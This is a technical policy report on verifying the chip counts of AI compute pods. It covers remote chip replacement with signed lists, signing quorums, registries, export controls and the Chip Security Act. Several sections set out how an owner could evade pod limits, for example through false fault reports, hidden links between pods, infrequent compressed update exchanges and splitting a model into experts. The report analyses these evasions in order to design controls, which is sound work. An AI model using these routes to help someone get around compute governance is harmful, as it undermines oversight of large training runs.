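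It is reasonable to plan for two to six chip swaps a year in each pod, or about 3 to 9 per cent of its chips. The upper end assumes that every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run led to a replacement, which is probably too high. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites an IBM report of monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, with many failures needing vendor repair. If those rates are per eight-GPU server, a pod's nine servers would have two to five hardware failures a year.

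At these rates, a fleet of 10,000 pods would need about 55 to 180 swaps a day. Inspectors could not attend them all, so the owner and the authority must be able to complete most of the procedure remotely.

### A remote replacement, step by step

Suppose list 5 names the 72 chips in a pod. Chip 17 fails, and the owner wants to install chip 73.

1. The owner reports the fault. If chip 17 can still sign, it signs its error record and a fresh nonce. If not, its neighbours sign a statement that it has stopped answering. The report fixes the date of the failure, so the owner cannot invent a fault after an inspector notices that a chip is missing.
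2. The authority marks chip 17's identity as retired in a registry that all verifiers share. The owner then cannot enter the same chip in another pod.
3. The verifier challenges chip 73 and checks its certificate, model and firmware. It also confirms that no other pod lists the chip. This excludes counterfeits, faster models and chips that already count elsewhere.
4. The authority signs list 6, which contains the pod's name, the new list number, an expiry date and a hash of list 5. The name and the hash prevent the owner from using an approval meant for a different pod or an earlier list.
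5. Each chip checks the signature and confirms that the new list number is higher than the one in its memory. It stores the new number and signs an acknowledgement. From then on, it rejects list 5.
6. The chips generate new link keys and send them only to members of list 6. If chip 17 still works, its old keys no longer decrypt the pod's traffic.
7. The verifier challenges all 72 chips at once, and each includes the number 6 in its answer. This confirms that chip 73 is in place and that the owner did not remove another chip during the repair.

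In symbols, the change is

*L*₆ = (*L*₅ − {chip 17}) ∪ {chip 73}

The chips can compare the two lists themselves and reject any repair that adds more chips than it removes, so a mistaken or forged approval cannot enlarge the pod.

The electronic steps should take seconds or minutes, a short time compared with the rest of a repair. On Lablup's cluster, reloading the model and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. Waiting for someone to approve the list could easily take longer.

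The owner should not choose the replacement chip, because every repair is an opportunity to bring in one prepared for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that someone who had compromised one production batch could not reliably buy chips from it. The supplier could also choose replacement chips at random.

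A technician may have to remove several chips to replace one. An NVL72 has four GPUs in each compute tray, so pulling out a tray with one failed GPU also removes three working ones. According to Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, reliability planning for such racks has to cover groups of connected trays as well as single machines. If the technician replaces the whole tray, the authority must retire four identities and approve four new ones. If the tray goes to a workshop for repair, the owner has to account for its three working chips until it returns.

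### Old lists, half-finished updates and lost connections

List 5 still has a valid signature after the authority issues list 6, so chip 17 could rejoin the pod if the owner could reload list 5. The stored list number prevents this, as long as nobody can lower it. Petrie and Aarne describe the same protection for firmware, where a device accepts only versions numbered higher than a value in secure memory.

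Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests another way to store such a number, using antifuses in the small security blocks he proposes. Each new licence permanently changes one antifuse, so about 2,000 would cover daily licences for five years. A pod with six repairs a year would need 30 in that time, plus one for each renewal of its list.

A stored number doesn't help if the owner stops list 6 from reaching the chips, so each list also needs an expiry date, like the authorisations under an adjustable cap. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a device that locks down after three months without a firmware update. To enforce an expiry date, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot stop or turn back. Petrie's design needs no clock because each block counts its operations and stops when it reaches its allowance. To extend its allowance, the block generates a nonce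 and sends it to the authority, which signs a licence for that nonce only, so an old licence won't work. A chip could obtain the latest list in the same way.

An update can also stop halfway. Suppose 40 of the 71 remaining chips accept list 6 and the other 31 do not. The 40 updated chips work with chip 73, and the other 31 work with chip 17 if it still functions. In that case the owner has 73 chips in use, in groups of 41 and 32. If the chips accepted both lists during the changeover, all 73 could work together.

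Databases avoid such splits with a method called two-phase commit. Here, each chip would first store list 6 without using it and acknowledge receipt. After all 72 acknowledgements arrived, the authority would send a signed order to switch. A chip that missed the order could not communicate with the others until the order reached it.

A simpler method uses two separate updates. List 6 removes chip 17 and leaves 71 chips, which can return to work immediately. List 7 adds chip 73 when it is ready. The pod never has more than 72 authorised chips, and the removal needs less scrutiny than the addition because a removal can only make the pod smaller.

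The authority may be unreachable when a chip fails. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, to allow time to restore the connection, and sending nonces and licences by satellite or on a physical storage device in an emergency. Meanwhile, a pod whose list is still valid can continue with 71 chips. A longer validity period makes an outage matter less, but it also lets an owner keep using an old list for longer.

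Lablup's operators had a similar problem with commercial licences. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired machines could not rejoin the cluster. A training job that needed 60 servers failed to restart for hours. The operators solved this by switching to floating licences, which are not tied to a particular machine. A pod scheme cannot do the same, because its approvals must name individual chips.

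### A "broken" chip that still works

Remote replacement leaves the owner with the old chip. Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips can remotely replace 9 per cent of them each year. If only 3 per cent fail, the owner has 600 extra working chips after a year, enough for eight pods of 72. If none fail, the owner has 900 extra.

An unusually high rate of claims would be a reason to investigate, but it would prove little, since rates also vary widely between honest clusters. A fault report does not show that the chip is dead, either. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined tickets from a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs and found that 41 per cent recorded hardware faults, 13 per cent problems with the building or environment, and 46 per cent software faults. The paper's system for predicting GPU failures gave frequent false warnings, and in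 tests on one type of power fault only 22 per cent of its warnings were correct. ByteDance tuned a version for one kind of memory fault to avoid false alarms, and 80 per cent of that version's alerts were correct.

Some chips also have real faults but can still compute. Lablup's operators kept several servers out of large training jobs because they seemed slow, and such servers may not report an error. Other chips occasionally produce wrong numbers without any visible failure. An honest owner has good reason to remove either kind from a training run, but the removed chips might still be useful in a hidden cluster.

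The authority therefore needs control over what happens to the old chip, whether or not it is broken. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. An owner who sends in a working chip loses it, so false fault reports no longer increase the number of chips the owner has. The facility must check that it has received the right chip, because an owner could send a dead one of the same model and keep chip 17. A chip that can still sign can prove its identity, but for one that cannot, the facility would need another feature recorded at enrolment, such as a detailed image of the package.

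The authority could approve the replacement immediately and give the owner 30 days to return the old chip. At 900 replacements a year, about 74 old chips would be awaiting return at any time. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner might claim that chips had disappeared in transit. The authority could remove the incentive to do this by continuing to count a lost chip against the owner's limit.

Witnessed destruction avoids the risk of shipping failed chips. The owner keeps them in a sealed cabinet, and at the next visit an inspector checks their identities and watches their destruction. A site with 10,000 chips and a 5 per cent annual failure rate would collect about 42 chips a month. Witnessed destruction suits owners who do not want their hardware to leave the building, but someone has to guard the cabinet between visits, and the inspector needs a way to identify chips that no longer respond.

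Erasing the chip's identity key is the fastest option and needs no visit, but it gives the weakest protection. The chip can sign a statement that it is about to erase the key, but it can't use the key to confirm the erasure afterwards, so the verifier has to trust the firmware to carry it out. Without its key the chip can't rejoin a pod, but it may still be able to compute in a hidden cluster. A chip with a serious fault might not be able to erase its key at all. Erasing the key is a useful precaution while a chip waits for collection, but the chip still needs to be destroyed.

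### Two existing systems for recording changed parts

Intel already runs a registration service for servers whose set of processors can change. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect selected programs and their data from the rest of the machine. In a server with several SGX processors, the processors share a set of platform keys. When first set up, the server produces a "platform manifest", which the owner registers with Intel. Intel checks that the manifest comes from genuine processors it has not revoked, and can then issue certificates for the server's attestation keys.

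To add a processor later, the server produces an "add request". Intel checks the request against the registered server and issues a "platform membership certificate" for the new processor. The existing processors can then share the platform keys with it. In a pod, these steps correspond to checking the new chip and approving it as a member.

The process doesn't cover retiring the old processor. The server keeps its platform keys when a processor joins, so adding a new processor doesn't exclude one that has left. This is acceptable for a cloud customer, since the aim is to protect data on a server whose processors are all genuine, but a pod needs new link keys after every swap. Intel's service also has a single authority, the processor's maker.

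The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificates are closer to a parts list. The manufacturer signs a certificate that describes a computer's components, typically by maker, model and serial number, and links it to the machine's security chip. When someone later changes a component, the issuer can sign a "delta certificate" that refers to the original and records only what was added, modified or removed. For the pod above, it would record that chip 17 was removed and chip 73 was added.

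A chain of delta certificates gives an inspector the full repair history, which a new list alone doesn't. But the inspector needs every certificate in the chain, because if the owner withheld the latest one, the machine would still appear to have its earlier configuration. A pod scheme could keep delta certificates as the repair record, identify chips by their keys instead of serial numbers, and put the complete current list in every update.

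### Spare chips or a smaller pod

The owner can avoid waiting for approval by installing spare chips in advance. The authority checks the spares at enrolment and lists them as locked, so they cannot exchange data with the pod until a member fails. If the spares were not locked, a pod with 72 members and seven spares would have 79 usable chips.

Lablup's cluster shows how easily spare servers can be put to other work. It had 63 servers, of which large training jobs used 60. Operators often ran smaller jobs on the other three, so a spare was not always available after a failure. They also repeatedly avoided the same suspect servers, and Lablup found that the membership of large jobs became nearly fixed. This suggests that a fixed list need not disrupt training much, as long as repairs are quick.

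The number of spares a pod needs depends on the failure rate. The table shows how many spares a 72-chip pod needs to have at least a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year without a delivery, assuming that failures are independent and the spares do not fail.

| Chips failing per year | Expected failures | Spares needed | Spares as a share of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2 | 5 | 7% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 7 | 10% |
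| 9% | 6.5 | 11 | 15% |

These shares are similar to an estimate in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025), a study of two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a large American system. Cui projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to handle GPU failures. Raising GPU availability to 99.9 per cent would reduce the extra capacity needed to a quarter of that amount.

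Petrie and Aarne compare spares in a sealed enclosure to the extra memory in a solid-state drive, which keeps the drive working after parts of it fail. They expect spares to be easier to use in a rack with central switches, like the NVL72, than in Google's TPU networks. TPUs connect to each other in a grid, so one failed chip interrupts the routes through it.

Alternatively, failed chips could be left unreplaced until the next inspection. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, a pod inspected every three months would be missing 0.45 chips on average, or 0.6 per cent of its capacity. The inspector could supervise the installation of new chips and destroy the old ones on the same visit. Between visits, the count could only fall, and nobody would need to approve replacements urgently.

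Whether this is practical depends on the software. Some programs can't easily divide their work among 71 chips, although an owner who plans to use only 64 can lose eight without disruption. Meta's newer training method continues when part of a cluster fails, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that it would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent on about 100,000 GPUs. But when a GPU fails, the method drops its whole group of thousands of GPUs, which is far larger than a pod. For most owners, running short for a few weeks would probably be cheaper than buying 10 per cent more chips. Locked spares make more sense for pods that must always run at full size or that inspectors rarely visit.

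### Who signs the new list

The chip maker is the easiest choice to approve replacements because it has the enrolment records and already handles repairs. But it also profits from selling new chips, and its home government may be able to order it to refuse a customer. A domestic regulator has clearer authority over companies in its own country. A rival state would not accept either one as the only signer.

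An international scheme could require signatures from several states. Aarne and Petrie discuss two arrangements for approving changes to the rules on chips. In one, every approver must sign, so each has a veto. In the other, any *k* of *n* votes are enough. The same choice applies to repairs. If each state holds one key, a thief needs *k* keys to forge an approval, while *n* − *k* + 1 states can block a repair by refusing to sign. With five states, the possibilities include:

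| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge a list | Refusals needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so stronger protection against theft makes refusal easier. Requiring every signature also makes the system less reliable. If each state's signing service is offline 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a five-of-five system is unavailable 4.9 per cent of the time, and a three-of-five system only about 0.001 per cent.

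#### Stolen or lost keys

Besides a quorum, Petrie recommends keeping signing keys in hardware security modules and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does not expose the whole fleet. He also suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, because nobody could authorise any chip again if the keys were lost. Each backup needs strong protection too, since thieves could target it.

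Petrie also proposes building the authority's public keys permanently into the chip so that nobody can replace them, but then the authority can't replace them after a theft either. A scheme could include a reserve set of keys that nobody uses until the first set is compromised.

A thief with a repair key can do less damage if the chips limit what that key can authorize. They could allow it to replace one chip with another but never to expand the list beyond 72 entries. Raising that limit would require different keys and more signatures. A public log of list hashes would help expose forged lists, since the verifier could request the hash of the current list from each chip and check that it appears in the log.

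A legitimate approver can also cheat, for example by secretly signing two replacements for the same failed chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar risk, in which an approver signs two conflicting firmware updates. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details of the device to further research.

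#### Refusing repairs as pressure

A signer could try to extract concessions by refusing to approve replacement chips. Without replacements, a 72-chip pod would shrink gradually, to about 56 chips after five years if 5 per cent fail each year, or 45 if 9 per cent do. An expiring list gives the signer far more power, because refusing to renew it can stop all 72 chips within months. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then disables everyone else's by refusing to sign.

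Their remedy for firmware is to require every approver's signature for new rules but let a smaller group, or even one approver, extend the current ones. A pod scheme could similarly require all the signers to raise a limit, a majority to approve a like-for-like repair, and only one to renew an unchanged list. But under the last rule, one friendly signer could keep renewing list 5 after the others had approved list 6, so verifiers would still have to check which list each chip was using.

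Some governments might want a veto over repairs. Aarne and Petrie note that a power to stop AI development could be seen as a way to require all major states to consent to it. That argument applies to decisions about what chips may do, but it is much weaker for replacing a dead chip with an identical one, because the repair gives the owner nothing the agreement did not already allow.

#### Key tables from several states

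Before signing, each state has to know that chip 73's key belongs to a genuine chip. Petrie and Aarne propose that the parties monitoring production each provide a separate key table, which would let the signers check this without relying on one maker. But if a key must appear in every table, each state again has a veto, because it could block a repair by leaving the new key out of its own table, even if a majority of signatures is enough. The rule for the tables therefore has to match the rule for signatures.

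A missing entry might also be due to an honest delay. The parties could publish the keys of replacement chips when the chips leave the factory, which would give them time to settle disagreements before an owner needs a repair. Owners would then use only replacement chips already listed in enough tables.

### What the list reveals

A permitted-chip list contains commercially and militarily sensitive information. It can show how many chips an owner has, which models they are and how they are grouped. Successive lists also reveal purchases and failures, which a competitor might use to estimate how hard the owner runs its hardware. If the registry includes locations, it could help an attacker choose a target.

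Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think a registry of chip owners, and ideally of chip locations, will be necessary for the foreseeable future. Inspectors need it to select chips for examination, and governments need it to identify who is responsible for a violation. It also helps them find stockpiles of chips without the security hardware. A scheme could do without a registry only if chips were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations themselves, and faced no competition from uncontrolled chips.

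The authority could keep the registry confidential and publish only one hash for each list. The hash would come from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. An owner could then prove that a single chip is on the list without revealing the others. For 72 chips, the proof needs seven hashes, or 336 bytes with SHA-384. Each entry should include a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone with the maker's key table could hash every known key and find out which chips were on the list.

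Hiding the entries makes duplicates harder to find, because the same chip will have different hashes on two lists if they use different random numbers. Someone therefore has to compare the actual identities across all pods. The regulator could do this in a domestic scheme. Rival states would have to agree on a body that could see every list, or accept that each of them could verify its own chips more thoroughly than anyone else's.

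## What a verified count can be used for, and where it falls short

A government could use a verified count to exempt small pods from export limits, to confirm that a buyer still has the chips it bought, to check that a developer's training reports are complete, or to verify compliance with a treaty. A count good enough for one of these purposes may not be good enough for another.

### Exempting small pods from export limits

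The simplest use is still export control, the subject of the RAND paper that introduced the fixed set. A government that restricts powerful chips could allow freer sales of them if they worked only in small pods. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an owner who can prove that its clusters are small and have little outside bandwidth might not have to disclose what it runs on them. Such a cluster may be too small to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that a malicious actor could get the same computing power from uncontrolled chips.

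The exemption could also protect owners from a licensing authority. If a chip's licence lapsed, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always allows work in small clusters. However, nobody could reliably force an owner to update this baseline, so an owner could keep exploiting any loophole in its definition of a small cluster.

Chip makers would gain customers from such an exemption, but O'Gara and colleagues think a government would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing controls. They consider it more feasible for such mechanisms to keep controls from spreading to more countries. American legislators have made a similar argument for tracking chips' locations. The *Chip Security Act* (2025 bill text from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office) states that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

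### Showing that purchased chips have not been diverted

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips for a data centre, and the seller has a record of each chip's public key. If all 10,000 answer a fresh challenge from the approved site, none is missing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator could prove that none is missing by showing that all its chips are networked together. An unlisted chip would not affect the result, so the verifier doesn't have to rule out hidden connections, which is the hardest part of checking a pod. The verifier does need evidence of the chips' location, and it has to repeat the check because the owner could move them the next day.

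In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable.

It also matters who does the counting. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys NVIDIA chips, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion, which it denies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". NVIDIA is the seller, so an investigator has good reason to want independent evidence, such as signed answers to a challenge issued by a government itself.

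Even a correct count at the right address doesn't show who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country without importing anything. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that addresses this separately. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in countries including China. An operator can also need a licence if it starts supplying such companies from chips it already has.

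### Checking that training reports are complete

Some rules require developers to report training runs above a certain size. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could report only some of the chips it used.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 35,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate. The run takes about 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. If the developer reports only 10,000 of the chips, the total appears to be 3.1 × 10²⁵, well below it. Every signed measurement from those chips could still be accurate, so the verifier would discover the omission only by finding out which other chips were connected.

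A count also makes it possible to check what a developer has not done, by a method called compute accounting. Each chip signs a record of its work, and the verifier compares the total with the capacity of all the chips:

unexplained time = (number of chips × hours) − declared work − idle time

For example, 1,000 chips can run for a total of 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner declares 690,000 chip-hours of work and the chips record 25,000 idle chip-hours, 5,000 are unexplained. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak rate, those 5,000 chip-hours are enough for 7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/14,000 of the old reporting threshold.

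A small gap matters more when the owner has more chips. A company with a million chips that left the same share of chip time unexplained could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations in 14 months. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a developer might spread its work over several data centres or cloud providers, so that no single verifier could count all of it.

### Verifying a treaty

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a treaty could prohibit large training runs. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips, then rule out the facilities that could not support a large run, and monitor the rest. A pod limit could let inspectors rule out more facilities. According to the paper, however, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

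A treaty also has to cover undeclared chips. Petrie and colleagues expect an international body would need to monitor all relevant chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

Whether states would keep such an agreement depends partly on how quickly verifiers detect violations. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when the agreement would be stable. They suggest three conditions:

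- Detection is fast enough that a state that defects has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows.
- The participants believe that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- They do not consider winning the race much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

A rough calculation shows how these figures fit together. If the existing balance is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, the expected value of defecting is

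0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01

or almost the same as complying. Slower detection would raise the chance of winning and make defection more attractive. The model treats a complicated political decision as a single bet, so it is better for comparing conditions than for predicting what a government would do.

### From a pod limit to a training limit

When a government uses a pod limit to prevent large training runs, it relies on four premises:

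1. The pod holds the number of chips on its list.
2. No other chip is connected to it.
3. Its outside connection is too slow for several pods to train one model together.
4. One pod is too small to train a dangerous model alone.

If these claims are true of every pod, the owner cannot train a large model on them. Attestation and inspection can support the claims about the count and the connections. The claims about joint training and pod size depend on training methods and chip speeds, so they can become false even if nobody alters the pod.

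#### How much an error in the count matters

The argument still holds if the count is slightly off. If a pod has 67 chips instead of 64, it can do 5 per cent more work, which is unlikely to make a safe pod dangerous.

A software flaw shared by the whole fleet is much worse, because one cheap attack would then work on every chip, as Rohlf (2024) warns in a sceptical essay on hardware controls. So a verifier can't treat 10,000 valid signatures as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

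A hidden connection does more damage than a hidden chip. As described earlier, one compromised chip in each pod could carry training results between pods, and each pod's chip count would still be correct.

### Can pods train together over a slow link?

Consider a model with 100 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a full exchange of updates between pods is

100 × 10⁹ × 2 = 200 GB

which takes 200 seconds at one gigabyte per second. Suppose each training step takes a pod 10 seconds of computation. If the pods exchange updates after every step, they spend 10 seconds computing and 200 seconds waiting, so training takes 21 times as long as it would with an instant connection.

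Suppose the pods exchange updates only once every 500 steps. They compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 200, which makes training 4 per cent slower. If they keep computing during the exchange, they may lose no time.

The table compares this connection with the proposed limit of 125 kilobytes per second, described in the discussion of outside bandwidth. It assumes that the pods send and receive at the same time and stop computing during the exchange. The last row also assumes that they compress the updates a hundredfold.

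| How the pods exchange updates | Training time at 1 GB/s | Training time at 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 21 times as long | 160,000 times as long |
| Every 500 steps | 1.04 times | 321 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed | 1.0004 times | 4.2 times |

A limit of one gigabyte per second therefore does almost nothing to stop pods that exchange updates rarely. The stricter limit is very effective unless the owner also compresses the updates, in which case training takes only about four times as long. An owner with enough pods and patience might accept that delay.

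*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aimed for a slowdown of about 100 times. It also assumed hundredfold compression, but with a larger model, shorter steps and an exchange every 100 steps instead of every 500. The effect of the same limit can evidently vary by a factor of 25 depending on the assumptions.

#### What the experiments found

Exchanging updates less often can make the model worse, because the pods' copies diverge between exchanges. The proposal reviews experiments with DiLoCo, in which each pod trains its own copy and the pods periodically combine their changes. With a 150-million-parameter model, exchanging updates every 500 steps gave results similar to ordinary training. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps, after adjusting for computation, and worse still at 500. Related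 methods also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model, but apparently without that adjustment, so it is unclear how much efficiency they lost.

The evidence for compression comes from a different task, fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. There, a method called CocktailSGD made the updates 117 times smaller without harming performance. The proposal multiplies the savings from the two methods to get a factor of 10,000, and acknowledges that this is imprecise.

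These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters. They cast doubt on the claim about slow links but don't show how much quality a large model would lose. A government setting a limit now should test current methods on models close to the size it wants to prevent. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI developers have a strong commercial interest in training across several sites, so these methods will probably improve even if nobody is trying to evade a pod limit.

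#### Splitting the model between pods

An owner could instead use pipeline parallelism, giving each pod a different group of the model's layers and passing intermediate results from one pod to the next. The pods then don't have to exchange updates for the whole model, but they must send a long list of numbers for every token.

The proposal considers an owner that claims to answer users' questions with 128 pods but secretly trains one very deep model across them. If each token needs 5,000 numbers of 16 bits, a connection of 125 kilobytes per second can carry

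(125,000 × 8) / (5,000 × 16) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even a hundredfold improvement would allow only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than in Meta's largest Llama 3 run. The limit is therefore much more effective against pipeline training than against infrequent exchanges. One experiment used pipeline training for a model with a billion parameters over links of 500 megabits per second, 500 times the proposed limit. Designs that send fewer numbers per token could narrow the gap.

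### Is one pod too small to matter?

A pod may not need any partners if its chips are fast enough. The MIRI draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s two years. On its drafters' assumptions, 64 chips would need the following time:

| Speed of each chip | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| Same as an H100 | 183 days |
| 4 times an H100 | 46 days |
| 10 times an H100 | 18 days |

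All three pods would pass a limit of 64 chips. A limit set in H100-equivalents would distinguish between them, but it would not account for better training methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, the effect is the same as tripling the size of every pod.

Some useful work also needs very little communication between pods. The proposed bandwidth limit deliberately leaves room for text, which can be used as training data. At the generation speed the proposal takes from Meta's figures, a pod of 128 H100s produces about 8,000 tokens per second. A hall with 79 such pods could generate about 1.6 trillion tokens in a month without exceeding the limit, and the owner could use this text to train a model elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, can also be divided, with many pods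 generating attempts and one group of chips updating the model.

Petrie and colleagues describe another workaround that uses a "mixture of experts", a system in which separate networks handle different kinds of input. An owner could train each network in its own pod and combine them afterwards. The chips in one pod could not easily detect that their network was part of a larger system. Smaller networks should limit how capable the whole system can become, so Petrie and colleagues suggest setting size limits somewhat lower to allow for this workaround.

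A training limit also does not restrict how the owner uses a finished model. For example, the owner could use a small pod to search software for security flaws, and the computation would be the same whether they wanted to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Smaller pods, slower links and workload checks

Making pods smaller reduces what each one can do, and it can limit training more than running a model because training needs more memory. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes, to hold the model and the information for updating it. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they can easily run this model but would have difficulty training it without borrowing memory from the host computer.

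But smaller pods make joint training easier if each one keeps the same outside connection. Suppose the authority divides a 128-chip pod into eight pods of 16. For the same amount of data, each small pod takes 80 seconds per step instead of 10, so 500 steps take 40,000 seconds. The compressed exchange still takes 16,000 seconds, so training takes 1.4 times as long as it would without the exchange, instead of 4.2 times. To prevent this, the authority would have to reduce each pod's bandwidth in proportion to its number of chips. This might not harm ordinary users much, because a pod an eighth of the size also handles less text.

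The authority could also reduce the original pod's bandwidth limit. The earlier calculation allowed 17 bits per token, but according to the proposal, software should be able to compress text to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, a pod that processes 40,000 tokens per second needs only five kilobytes per second. With that limit, training with the compressed exchange would take 81 times as long. Owners would have to compress all their text, and pods that handle images or video would need separate rules.

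Another option is to restrict only the data leaving the pod. Sending generated text takes about 17 kilobytes per second without compression. Limiting outgoing data to that rate would make the same training take about 25 times as long, while the pod could still receive long documents quickly.

If these limits aren't enough, the verifier has to check what the chips are computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking for patterns typical of large training runs, such as steady use of the chips near their peak and regular bursts of communication. An owner could disguise these patterns with irrelevant computation. A record that the verifier can test by repeating part of the work is harder to fake, but rival states would need a data centre they both trusted to repeat it.

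Petrie and colleagues propose two further checks for systems made of several networks. Developers could report basic facts about each training run, so that a regulator could notice many similar runs happening at once. The hardware could also require an authenticated connection to a human user, which would make it harder to feed one network's output to another as if a person had written it. These checks would reduce the privacy that makes a pod limit attractive.

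### The Chip Security Act

American legislation has focused on diversion. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism that helps show where they are. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, with Bill Foster, a Democrat, among its sponsors. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a House committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026.

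The Act's supporters then sought to include it in Congress's annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already contained it, and that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with legislators but not endorsed them. On 3 December 2026, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final package. Her sources said the bills had changed little. The Act was not yet law on that date, because Congress still had to publish the final text and pass the package.

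Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Earlier drafts suggest what inventory monitoring could mean. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certification by an American company that all the chips are accounted for, if it has secure and continuous control of them;
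- location checks by "ping", in which a chip answers a signal over the network.

The first two involve counting chips, but an inspector could confirm that all 10,000 were in the hall without learning whether the owner had connected them into 150 pods or one cluster.

An August amendment text, also from the House Rules Committee (2025), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require location verification with technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect. The drafts address tampering mainly by requiring reports. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, licence holders would have to tell the government promptly if they had credible information that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further safeguards, including their resistance to tampering and the cost of defeating them on a large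 scale. This study is a plausible route for pod attestation to enter American law.

### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association also expects mandatory tracking to be costly for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

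Foster, a legislator who supports the bill, gives a different account of NVIDIA's position. He told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation, so the account rests on his recollection.

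Other evidence suggests that tracking is possible. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that supports the Act, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100s. It objects that the industry wants proof from worldwide deployment before anyone can require deployment. Citing two people with direct knowledge, Reuters reported that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. But Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are, so this is better evidence that tracking works with honest owners than that it would work with smugglers.

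The cost may also be modest. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found pings the cheapest of the bill's options. The article also describes pings as the hardest to evade.

#### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will help verify their identity and location during American government inspections. NVIDIA also plans physical checks after delivery. It has not said what happens to customers that fail to comply.

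That is a small part of the market. The four largest cloud companies alone had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages by March 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software works with Hopper and newer GPUs but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A fleet of Hopper H100s can therefore appear in the inventory with weaker proof of identity.

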